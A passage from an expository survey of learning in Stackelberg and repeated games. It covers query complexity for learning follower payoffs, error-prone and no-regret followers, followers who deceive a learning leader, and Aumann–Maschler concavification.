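With three leader actions, the commitments form a triangle and the borders are straight lines. The leader finds one point on a border by binary search, then searches nearby for a second point, which determines the line. With m actions, the leader needs m − 1 points for each border. Making sure that no region has been missed is harder.

Letchford and colleagues, who first studied this problem in 2009, looked for regions by querying random commitments. According to Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, the number of queries this takes is of order

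$$\frac{1}{V}\,n\log n+mn^2L$$

where n is the number of follower actions and V is the size of the smallest region. The cost of finding the borders, mn²L, is manageable. The cost of finding the regions may not be, because 1/V can be as large as about 2 to the power mL. The method can be very slow even when the leader has only two actions.

Peng and colleagues replace the random queries with a check of corners. For each response seen so far, their algorithm keeps an outer estimate of its region, bounded by the borders found up to that point, and queries every corner of the estimate. A response that is best at every corner is also best everywhere between them, so if the follower gives the expected response each time, the estimate is exact. Any other response points to a border the leader hasn't found. The total is of order mn²L plus the number of corners, which is at most

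$$n\binom{m+n}{m}.$$

With two leader actions and ten follower actions, this limit is 660. With ten of each, it is about 1.8 million.

No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every game. Peng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the leader wants one particular response, and the follower gives it only if the leader divides its play almost evenly among a certain half of its actions. The leader knows everything about the follower's payoffs except which half this is and whether it exists. No way of dividing play would work for two different halves, so a failed query rules out at most one. With 20 leader actions there are 184,756 possible halves, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. A leader who knew the follower's payoffs could find the best commitment in the 20-action game by solving 22 linear programs.

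Learning payoffs is much easier in security games. Peng and colleagues' method needs on the order of n³L queries for n targets, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each query is an attack. The best earlier method needed about n^6.5 L queries. Doubling the number of targets therefore multiplies the bound by 8 instead of about 90. This reduction is possible because an attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well that target is covered. To check the region for target A, the defender covers A as heavily as the known borders allow and removes all cover from targets that the attacker has never struck. If the attacker still chooses A, it would not prefer any of those other targets anywhere in the estimated region, so one query replaces checking every corner.

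Bacchiocchi and colleagues found several problems with Peng and colleagues' general algorithm. It assumes that no region is extremely small and that borders don't coincide or meet in certain ways. It also assumes that the follower breaks ties as the algorithm requires, which matters because the follower is often indifferent at a corner. Even when these assumptions hold, a binary search can stay inside one region and never cross a border, or a random commitment can lie so close to a border that the search takes exponentially many steps.

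Their own algorithm draws its random commitments from a grid of limited precision and queries points just inside the corners, where there are no ties. It finds the best commitment with probability at least 1 − ζ, using a number of queries of order

$$n^2\left(m^7L\log\frac{1}{\zeta}+\binom{m+n}{m}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Dropping the assumptions is expensive on paper. With ten leader actions, m⁷ is a million times larger than the m in the earlier bound. These are worst-case limits, however, and don't tell a leader how many queries a typical game would take. Both bounds are polynomial if the number of actions on either side is fixed.

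So far the leader has faced one follower with fixed payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a follower whose type is drawn afresh each round, when the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. If the leader sees only the follower's actions, then in some games with a small, fixed number of actions and types, every algorithm's total shortfall from the best commitment can reach the order of 2 to the power 2L, where L is the number of bits used to represent each payoff. With 32-bit payoffs that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. In these games the leader earns something only in a tiny region where every type gives the same response, and commitments outside it all produce identical feedback, so the leader can't tell whether it is getting closer. With a single type and the same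 small number of actions, binary search would need a number of queries that grows only in proportion to L.

The problem becomes manageable if the leader learns the follower's type after each round. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm estimates how common each type is, maps the regions of the types that appear often enough, and discards commitments that are clearly too poor. It then repeats these steps with half the tolerance. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Rangers would therefore benefit from finding out which gang of poachers set a snare as well as where it was.

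### Followers who make mistakes

A follower who always gives its best response reveals which action it prefers, but not by how much. A follower who sometimes errs reveals both, because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, use the quantal response model, in which the probability of response j to commitment x is

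$$y_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_2(x,j)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_2(x,k)}}$$

Here λ measures how accurately the follower chooses. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never errs. Comparing any two responses gives

$$\ln\frac{y_j}{y_k}=\lambda\,\big[U_2(x,j)-U_2(x,k)\big]$$

so a leader who knows λ can turn the follower's frequencies into differences between its payoffs.

Suppose the attacker who values A at 3 and B at 2 has a λ of 2. When the guard covers each target half the time, the attacker chooses A in 73% of rounds, so the defender can calculate that attacking A is worth 0.5 more to the attacker than attacking B. When the guard covers A only a quarter of the time, the attacker chooses A in 97% of rounds, and the difference is 1.75. The difference is linear in c, so these two commitments are enough for the defender to calculate that it reaches zero at the border, c =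 3/5. The defender doesn't need to know that the attacker's values are whole numbers.

In general, a leader with m actions needs only m queries if it can see the follower's exact response probabilities, however many actions the follower has. Usually it sees a single action each time. Wu and colleagues show that the number of queries is then of order

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

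where ε is the error the leader will accept in its estimates, δ is the chance of failure, and ρ is about 1/n for a typical error-prone follower. This grows roughly with mn, while the worst case for a perfect follower is exponential.

Learning from an error-prone follower has the advantage in large games. With two targets and a perfectly rational attacker, binary search would be quicker. Halving the estimation error ε takes only one more step of a binary search, but four times as many observations of an error-prone follower.

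Mistakes also reveal payoffs from actions that a perfect follower would never take, which can matter a great deal. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower always gets 1 from its better action and 0.9 from its worse one. If the follower always chooses the better action, the leader gets 0.9 from its own first action and 1.1 from its second, so the leader should play the second. If the follower chooses the worse action, the leader gets 100 from its first action and loses 99 from its second. Experiments with people have put λ at 7.6 for payoffs between 0 and 1. With that λ, the follower chooses the worse action 32% of the time, and the leader averages about 32 from its first action and −31 from its second.

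Wu and colleagues take λ as known. A wrong value would scale all the estimated differences by the same factor, which would leave the border between A and B at 3/5. A follower whose mistakes didn't fit the model at all would be a more serious problem, though the method also worked in simulated games where the follower departed from strict quantal response.

### Followers who are learning too

In many repeated games, both players move at once without announcing a strategy, so Column has to learn from experience how Row plays. If Column uses a no-regret algorithm, Row can still get most of the benefit of commitment. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a Row who knows Column's payoffs can average as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value in a long enough game. Row does this by playing the same mixed strategy every round. Column's total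 regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so Column can't keep choosing a worse response in a fixed share of them.

In the game with Up and Down, Row can get close to its Stackelberg value of 3.5 but not reach it, because it must play Down slightly more often than Up to give Column a reason to choose Right. Suppose Column's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100.

| Row's share of Up | Column's loss per round of Left | Maximum rounds of Left | Row's average is at least |
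|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.02 | 5,000 | 2.49 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 1,000 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 500 | 3.30 |

Giving Column a stronger reason to play Right lowers Row's payoff a little in every round but gets Column to respond well sooner. In longer games, Row can move closer to the even mixture. Zhang and colleagues show that if Column's regret over T rounds is at most of order f(T), Row can keep its total shortfall to the order of √(T f(T)), and that this is essentially the best Row can do.

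Deng and colleagues' guarantee requires that Column has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The guarantee also covers only one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the player facing them earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value.

Against some learners, Row can do even better than its Stackelberg value. Many common no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues give this example, in which "+" stands for a very small positive payoff.

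| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, + | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row's Stackelberg value is 0, but Row can average about 1 a round over the whole game by switching actions halfway through. Row plays Top for the first half, and Column settles on Left. Row then switches to Bottom, and Left's total soon turns negative. Middle is now Column's best response, but its total fell so far in the first half that it needs the rest of the game to recover. Column therefore plays Right, whose total is zero, and Row gets 2 a round.

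Column can protect itself with a stronger kind of algorithm called no-swap-regret. Across the rounds in which it played a given action, such an algorithm does about as well as if it had played any other single action instead. Deng and colleagues prove that Row then can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or Column has only two actions.

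### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

Row needed to know Column's payoffs in all these examples. Zhang and colleagues ask whether Row could learn them during play, and prove that it sometimes can't, even if it knows Column is one of only two types. One, the stubborn type, does better with Right whatever Row plays. The other, the matching type, does better with Left when Row plays Top and with Right when Row plays Bottom.

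| Outcome | Row | Stubborn Column | Matching Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Row's best strategy against the stubborn type is to play Bottom, which gives it a payoff of 0.1. Against the matching type, Row can play Top only slightly more often than Bottom. Column then learns to play Left, and Row's payoff averages nearly 0.5.

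Suppose Column plays Right every round. If Column is the stubborn type, Row earns 0.1 less per round from Top than from Bottom, so a method that brings Row's average shortfall against this type down to zero must play Bottom in almost every round. But then the matching type can also play Right every round with almost no regret, because Right is its best response to Bottom. Row sees the same moves from both types, so it plays the same way against both and earns 0.1 a round against the matching type instead of 0.5.

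Row could test Column by playing Top for a while. The matching type loses 1 each time it answers Top with Right, but a no-regret algorithm is allowed some losses, so it can keep playing Right through a short test. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the matching type switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm only if Row plays Top more often than is normal for a method that does well against the stubborn type. This switch keeps the matching type's regret low against any opponent.

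The result has two limits. Zhang and colleagues design the learner to defeat one particular method of Row's, and ordinary learning algorithms are not designed that way. The proof also shows only that Row's shortfall cannot shrink to zero, so it could still be very small. If Row began a very long game by playing Top for 1% of the rounds, the matching type would have to switch to Left, because its regret would be too high if it didn't and Row kept playing Top. Against the stubborn type, this test would lower Row's average payoff per round by only 0.001.

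*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a more positive result for learners whose regret must stay low throughout the game, not just at the end. Such a learner can't ignore a test for long, even early in the game. If none of Column's response regions is too small, Row can carry out any query algorithm during play by repeating each commitment until Column has to give its best response, recording that response, and moving on to the next query.

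Learning payoffs this way can be extremely slow against a mean-based learner. Such a learner gives every past round equal weight, so each new commitment has to last long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds. If each test had to last as long as all the earlier ones together, 20 tests would take about 500,000 times as long as the first. Brown and colleagues prove that in some games the time needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but polynomially against a no-swap-regret learner. Learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of the game, such as online gradient descent, also respond quickly to new commitments.

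Row can do much better if it knows how Column updates its strategy. The matching type could hide because nothing forced it to react to Top. Suppose instead that Row knows Column uses multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each action's probability by a number that depends on its latest payoff, here e^(0.1 × payoff), and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Row can also see these probabilities, which start at 50% each for Left and Right. Row can then tell the two types apart after a single round of Top, because the matching type plays Left with probability 52.5% and the stubborn type with probability 49.75%.

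The size of the change also shows how much better one action is than the other against Top, and Row can measure the same difference for Bottom. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach works for a broad family of rules called mirror ascent, if Row knows the rule and its step sizes. If the updates are noisy, Row repeats each action and averages the results. Exploration can take up a share of the game that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, so Row's average shortfall also goes to zero.

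When both players have only two actions, Row needs to know even less about how Column learns. Row only has to know that each change in Column's strategy is an improvement against Row's last move. The direction of the change then shows which action Column prefers, so Row can find the border by binary search without knowing Column's payoffs in advance.

Learning still takes time, and in a game of fixed length the leader can't recover what it loses while learning. A seller who knows a buyer's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay, can charge it from the first day, while a seller who has to discover it will ask too little on some days and lose the sale on others. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies leaders who commit in advance to a plan for the whole game. It gives a repeated pricing game in which a leader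 who knows the follower's payoffs earns strictly more than any leader who has to learn them, even though the follower thinks only about the current round. A far-sighted follower, like the opponents in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), would also consider how its responses affect what the leader does later, so the leader could no longer assume that those responses reveal the follower's true payoffs.

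## Misleading a player who is trying to learn

A follower who knows that a leader is learning from its responses can respond as a follower with different payoffs would. In the original two-target game, the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If the defender knows these values, the attacker gets 3/4 a round and the defender loses 1/4. Gan and colleagues consider an attacker that behaves as if both targets were worth 1 to it.

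Suppose the defender uses the binary search from the previous section and again knows only that each value is 1, 2 or 3.

| Cover of A | Attacker's true payoff from A | Attacker's true payoff from B | Honest attack | False attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | A | A |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | A or B | B |
| 5/8 | 9/8 | 5/8 | A | B |
| 9/16 | 21/16 | 9/16 | A | B |

The defender concludes that the attacker switches targets at 1/2, the only possible border from 1/2 up to 9/16, and settles on covering each target half the time. The attacker then strikes A in every round and gets 3/2, twice what it got before, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. The attacker lost 1/2 and 3/4 on its last two false responses, and it makes this back within two rounds.

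The defender can't detect the lie from these responses, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would have given the same ones. An even cover would leave that attacker indifferent between the targets, so it too could strike A every time.

The attacker has to know the defender's payoffs to choose this lie. Suppose the defender loses 2 instead of 1 if an attack on A succeeds. If the attacker again pretends to value both targets equally, the defender would rather have it strike B, so the defender covers A slightly more than half the time. The attacker must then strike B to keep up the pretence, and it gets about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would have got by being honest. Its best lie is now to pretend that A is worth twice as much to it as B. The defender then covers A with probability 2/3, and the attacker strikes A and gets 1.

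### Why the best lie leads back to maximin

In both versions, the attacker's best lie is to pretend that its gains equal the defender's losses. That would make the game zero-sum, so the defender responds with its maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, whatever the attacker really wants, one of its best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If the maximin strategy gives every target some cover but none complete cover, every best lie has this effect, and pretending that the game is zero-sum is one of them.

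The reason is that a learning defender never accepts less than its maximin payoff, which it could guarantee without learning anything. Whatever lie the attacker tells, the defender will therefore give the target it expects to be struck at least the cover needed for that payoff. At best, the attacker can strike its favourite target at the maximin level of cover, and the zero-sum lie achieves this.

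Learning the attacker's type was worth 1/4 a round when the attacker was honest, but it is worth nothing against this liar, because the defender could have chosen an even cover without any queries. The defender even does slightly worse than if it had never tried to learn, since it expects to lose about 2.44 over the four queries in the table, compared with 2 over four rounds of maximin.

Gan and colleagues' model leaves out such costs. It treats learning as a single step in which the attacker reports a type, on the assumption that learning is short compared with the rounds that follow. It also assumes that the attacker behaves like the reported type forever. An attacker might sometimes gain more by dropping the pretence once the defender has settled on a strategy, but this would reveal the lie. An attacker that pretends to be zero-sum often has no reason to drop the pretence. If the defender's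 maximin strategy gives every target partial cover, a zero-sum attacker would be indifferent between the targets, so the liar can attack the one it actually prefers and still behave as a zero-sum attacker could.

### Policies that remove the incentive to lie

The lie works because the defender always plays the best strategy against the type it has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy that specifies a strategy for each type it might learn. The attacker knows the policy and decides which type to imitate.

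In the original two-target game, the defender could keep the 3/4 and 1/4 cover for an attacker that appears to value A at 3. If the attacker appears to value both targets at 1, the defender could cover A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker that really had those values would then strike B, worth 0.51 to it, rather than A, worth 0.50. An attacker that values A at 3 but pretends to value both targets at 1 has to do the same, so it gets 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest. The drawback is that the defender loses 0.51 instead of 0.50 to an attacker that really values both targets equally.

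The defender shouldn't reduce B's cover for every type. If it covered B with probability 0.24 against an honest attacker who values A at 3, that attacker would switch to B and the defender would lose 0.76. Changing its strategy for only one type isn't enough either if the attacker can imitate any type. The attacker could pretend to value A at 1.1, so that the defender covers A with probability 0.52, and get 1.43 by striking A. The defender therefore has to choose its strategies for all the types together.

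To do this it needs a way to compare policies. The defender's payoff against the worst type won't do, because no policy can earn more than the maximin payoff against an attacker who really is the zero-sum type. By that standard, believing every report would be as good as any other policy. Gan and colleagues instead measure a policy's efficiency, which for a policy π is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{U_1\big(\pi(\beta_\theta)\big)}{V(\theta)}$$

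where β_θ is the type that an attacker of type θ does best to report, the numerator is what the defender then gets, and V(θ) is what it would have got if that attacker had been honest. All payoffs must be non-negative, so in the two-target game let the defender get 1 if it prevents an attack and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the attacker values B at 1, and A at either 3 or 1. A defender who believes every report gets 1/2 from the first type instead of 3/4, for an efficiency of 2/3. The policy with the reduced cover has an efficiency of 0.98, and a smaller reduction would bring it even closer to 1. These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. If every outcome were worth one more to the defender, believing every report would have an efficiency of 6/7.

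Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the most efficient policy in a security game with a finite list of types. It tests whether a policy can reach a given efficiency, say 90%, and finds the highest possible figure by binary search. In each test it takes the types in order, starting with the one that would give the defender most if it were honest. For each type, it finds the lowest cover of each target that meets two conditions:

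- the defender still gets at least 90% of its honest payoff from this type if the attack comes there
- no earlier type would gain by imitating this one.

The algorithm then lets the type choose its favourite target under those covers. Because of the order, it only has to prevent earlier types from imitating later ones. If a later type imitates an earlier one, the defender still gets at least 90% of a payoff that was at least as large to begin with. If any policy reaches the required efficiency, the algorithm finds one that makes honesty the best choice for every type. It took about eight minutes with 5,000 types and 500 targets, not counting the time to solve the game for each honest type.

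Like the fast methods for security games in earlier sections, this algorithm works because a target's payoffs depend only on its own cover. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general games. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who knows how likely each type is and wants the highest average payoff. The leader's problem is as hard to approximate as finding a single commitment for τ types, where the guarantee can't be much better than 1/τ of the best result.

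The leader can avoid this difficulty by adding a lottery to its policy and requiring that honesty be the best choice for every type. Linear programming then finds the best policy in polynomial time. Gan, Xu and colleagues give the example of a ranger who guards two areas against three equally likely types of poacher, one of which values both areas equally. If the poacher appears to be that type, the ranger covers the areas almost equally and tosses a coin to decide which gets slightly less cover. A poacher who lied to strike one particular area now has to strike the other area half the time. The lottery raises the ranger's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

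A defender without a list of types can use a simpler lottery, which Gan and colleagues base on quantal response. The defender plays the best strategy against the reported type but randomly steers the attacker to one of the targets that type would be equally willing to strike, favouring those where an attack does the least harm. This doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. In the two-target game, it reduces the payoff from pretending to value both targets equally from 3/2 to an average of 1, but an honest attacker gets only 3/4.

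### How much lying costs the leader

Gan and colleagues compared these policies in randomly generated security games, typically with 10 guards, 50 targets and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, believing every report was almost as efficient as the best policy, and the attacker's lies did the defender very little harm.

Adding the zero-sum type to the list changed the result. Every other type now had a reason to imitate it, and believing every report became much less efficient than the best policy. The best policy sometimes gave the defender nearly as much as it would have got from honest attackers. The quantal-response lottery usually fell between believing every report and the best policy.

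A defender therefore needs to know whether an attacker could credibly pretend to be the zero-sum type. Gan and colleagues think this type is natural in security, where the two sides are adversaries. It may be less credible in wildlife protection, where a poacher's payoffs can depend on which of a few animal products the poacher wants. If none of those products would make a poacher value the areas as the rangers do, the rangers can leave the zero-sum type off their list of possible attacker types.

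Gan, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in random games outside security. A leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually got nearly as much as with an honest one. The loss grew with the number of types and was clearer when some types' interests conflicted with the leader's more than others' did.

The average loss is small partly because a follower's lie can also help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With Gan, Xu and colleagues' payoffs, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A leader who has to commit to one action and knows the follower's true payoffs will defect, because the follower will defect anyway. If the follower pretends that it would rather cooperate with a leader who cooperates, the leader commits to cooperating and both get −1.

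Averages can also hide very bad cases. In another of their examples, the leader's first action earns it 1 against one type of follower and nothing against the other. Against the other type, its second action is better but earns only 0.01. The first type prefers the leader's second action, so it imitates the other type, and a leader who trusts what it learns always gets 0.01. If the types are equally likely, a leader who ignores the follower's responses and always plays the first action averages 0.5.

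### Followers who can imitate any payoffs

So far the follower has chosen its lie from a list of types or within the rules of a security game. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let it imitate any payoff matrix in any finite game. They prove that the follower can bring about every outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others. To find its best lie, the follower solves one linear program for each of its own actions j:

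$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i x_i\,U_2(i,j)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i\,U_1(i,j)\ \ge\ M\\ & \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

Here M is the leader's maximin payoff, and x is the commitment the follower wants the leader to make. The follower needs to know the leader's payoffs U₁ to write down the first constraint.

In the game with Up and Down, Row's maximin payoff is 2. If Column is honest, Row mixes its actions evenly and gets 3.5, while Column gets 1/2. Column can double its payoff to 1 by pretending that it always prefers Left, so that Row commits to Up and gets 2. Column can do about as well by pretending that it prefers Right only when Row plays Down almost all the time. Row then commits to doing so and gets about 3. So outside security games, a follower's best lie doesn't have to push the leader down to its maximin payoff.

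The simplest way for a follower to manipulate a leader is to pick one commitment, answer it with the response the follower wants, and answer every other commitment with whatever hurts the leader most. A leader who makes enough queries might notice that no payoff matrix would produce such behaviour. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always construct, in polynomial time, a payoff matrix that leads to the same outcome. The leader therefore can't expose a careful liar by checking whether the follower's responses fit some payoff matrix.

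The follower's false payoffs may leave the leader with several equally good commitments, and the leader might not choose the one the follower wants. The follower can usually prevent this by giving up an arbitrarily small part of its gain. The exception is when two of the leader's actions are tied for best against the same follower response. Birmpas and colleagues do not settle how a leader should defend itself, but they expect its best policy against unrestricted lies to be very hard to compute.

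### Making the pretence expensive

A leader can also discourage lying by making it reduce the follower's payoff over several rounds, but this doesn't work in pricing. According to the No Learning Theorem, a seller who faces the same patient, far-sighted buyer every day can't do better than offering the best fixed price every time. If the seller raised the price after each sale, the buyer would refuse some good offers to keep later prices low.

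Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, show that pricing is unusual in this respect, and that even a small change to the pricing problem can make learning worthwhile. In their example, a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. If the seller must use the same plan every round, its best plan is to charge 22 with probability 2/3 and 61 with probability 1/3. The buyer accepts or refuses before the price is drawn, so the buyer decides based on the average price of 35. The seller earns 23.33 a round on average.

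With two rounds, the seller can charge 61 in the first, then keep that price if the buyer accepts or switch to the random price if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 35 in each round by accepting, or 70 in total. By pretending to value it at 35, this buyer would gain nothing in the first round and 61 in the second. The buyer therefore accepts both times, and the seller's average rises to 26.17 a round.

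Albert and colleagues generalize this idea. Their leader plays its best single commitment in every round but the last, and uses what it has learned only in the last round. A follower who imitates another type has to choose responses that are worse for itself throughout the game to gain in one round. The method works if some group of types responds to that commitment differently from all the others, and the leader would prefer another commitment against that group. In randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of types grows, if no single action is always best for the leader.

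The defender in the two-target game can do something similar. Suppose the attacker values B at 1 and is equally likely to value A at 3 or 1. The defender covers A with probability 5/8 for two rounds. If the attacker strikes B both times, the defender covers each target with probability 1/2 in the third round. Otherwise it covers A with probability 3/4. An attacker who values A at 3 could strike B twice to pass as one who values A at 1, but this would lose it 1/2 in each of the first two rounds and gain it only 3/4 in the third, so it does better to strike A. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender's expected total loss over the three rounds is 1.375, compared with 1.5 for the best fixed cover.

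These plans work only if the leader can commit to them. A follower who expects the leader to use new information immediately will hide its type. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The leader also needs to know how likely each type is. Albert and colleagues point out that learning generally doesn't help a leader who cares only about the worst case. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but in their experiments, simple plans in which the leader learned during the first few rounds and then exploited the information came close to the best.

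Some followers can afford only a limited amount of deception. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a game in which the leader estimates a number that only the follower knows, using noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower has a budget C_T, which limits how far its actions can depart from its best responses over T rounds. (The budget counts the squares of these departures.) In the worst case, the leader's total shortfall compared with full information is of order

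$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\,T\}\}$$

Without manipulation, the leader's total shortfall grows only with log T. If the follower's budget grows as √T, so does the total shortfall, and the average per round still goes to zero. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the average does not go to zero. A simple rule that averages past observations achieves these rates without knowing the follower's budget. No learning rule can do better, because a leader who could tell similar types apart very accurately would give one of them a reason to imitate another.

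Güçlü and colleagues also give an example in which a small amount of manipulation helps the leader. The leader uses a poor learning rule whose average estimate is only 46% of the true value, and the follower's manipulation raises this to nearly 48%. This reduces the leader's shortfall by only about 0.3%. With a manipulation budget about 30 times as large, the shortfall is about 6% higher than with no manipulation.

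The leader can mislead the follower. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers that use upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. The leader first rewards one of the follower's actions until the follower's estimate of it is high, then switches to a strategy that suits the leader, under which that action is no longer the follower's best. This resembles the game in the previous section in which Row played Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. The leader doesn't gain from this tactic in every game.

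*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader playing against it can earn more than its Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero over time. By this definition, the mean-based algorithms of the previous section are manipulable and the no-swap-regret ones aren't.

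## Whether the gap closes over many rounds

In a long game, an informed player has to weigh what it gains now by using its knowledge against how much that reveals to its opponent. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the theory of this trade-off began in the early 1960s with reports that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

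Their basic model is the strict form of hidden game from the first section, in which the uninformed player knows the odds but never sees a payoff. Row is informed and Column is not, and they play either game A or game B over and over. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* gives the example of an attacker who jams a wireless sensor network and may see which channel it uses but can't measure how much data gets through. Both players care about their average payoff over a long game.

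### Conceal, reveal, or reveal in part

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) uses small examples to show that whether Row should use its knowledge depends on the payoffs. In each example, games A and B are equally likely, and the numbers are Row's payoffs. In one, which can be called the prize game, Row wins 1 in a single cell, and which cell that is depends on whether nature picked A or B.

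| Prize game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 1 | 0 |
| Game A, Bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 0 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 1 |

If the players met only once, Row would play Top in game A and Bottom in game B, and would average 1/2 whatever Column did. Over many rounds this is a poor strategy. Column sees Top, concludes that the game is A, and plays Right from then on, so Row never wins again. Row does better if it ignores what it knows and tosses a coin between Top and Bottom every round. It then averages 1/4, which is the most it can get in the long run.

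If Row knows how long the game lasts, it can still use its knowledge in the last round, because Column has no time to react. In a ten-round game, if Row conceals for nine rounds and plays the right row in the tenth, it averages 0.275 per round.

The penalty game has the same table with the signs reversed, so Row now loses 1 in the special cell. Row loses an average of 1/4 a round if it ignores its knowledge, but it can avoid any loss by playing Bottom in game A and Top in game B. This shows Column at once which game it is in, but Column can't use the information because Row's payoff in the chosen row is 0 whatever Column does.

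In the last example Column has three actions.

| Three-column game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Row reveals the game, Column plays Middle in A and Left in B, and Row gets nothing. If Row conceals it, Column plays Right, and Row's gains in one game cancel its losses in the other. Row can do better by partly revealing the game. Before the first round, it picks a row at random, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, and then plays that row forever.

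After seeing Top, Column now puts probability 3/4 on game A. Left would give Row an average of 3, Middle would give it 1, and Right would give it (3/4 × 2) − (1/4 × 2), which is also 1. The case where Column sees Bottom is the mirror image. Row therefore averages at least 1, compared with 0 if it fully reveals or fully conceals which game is being played.

### The concavification theorem

Let p be the probability that Column assigns to game A. If Row ignores its knowledge, the players are playing a single game whose payoffs are the averages of A's and B's, weighted by p and 1 − p. Let u(p) be the value of that game, meaning the payoff that Row can guarantee and that Column can hold Row to. In the prize game u(p) is p(1 − p), and in the penalty game it is −p(1 − p). In the three-column game it rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 at p = 3/4 and falls to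 0 at p = 1.

Row can change Column's belief p by letting its opening move depend on the game. The only constraint is that Column's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to p. To give Column belief p_s with probability λ_s, Row sends signal s with probability λ_s p_s / p in game A and λ_s(1 − p_s)/(1 − p) in game B. For Top in the three-column game, the probability in game A is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4, as used above.

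Once Row has sent its signal, it ignores its knowledge and earns u(p_s) a round. The best it can do with this kind of plan is

$$\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_s \lambda_s\,u(p_s)\ :\ \sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p,\ \ \sum_s\lambda_s=1,\ \ \lambda_s\ge 0\Big\}$$

The function cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, so cav u is shaped like a string stretched tight over the graph of u. In the prize game, the graph is already concave and the string lies on top of it, so Row gains nothing by revealing information. In the penalty game, the graph sags between its ends, and the string runs straight across at 0. In the three-column game, the string runs flat at a height of 1 between the two peaks.

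Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the value of the long game, so no other plan can earn Row more. The proof limits how much Column's belief can change. If Column knows Row's strategy, it can update its belief after every move. The expected squares of these changes add up to at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds, however long the game lasts. The belief therefore hardly changes in most rounds of a long game. This happens only when Row acts in nearly the same way in both games, and Row then earns about u at the current belief. Those beliefs average to p, so Row's average payoff can't be much above cav u(p).

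Renault's version of the argument also shows how fast the extra advantage disappears. If M is the largest payoff in either game, ignoring signs, the value of the game with T rounds satisfies

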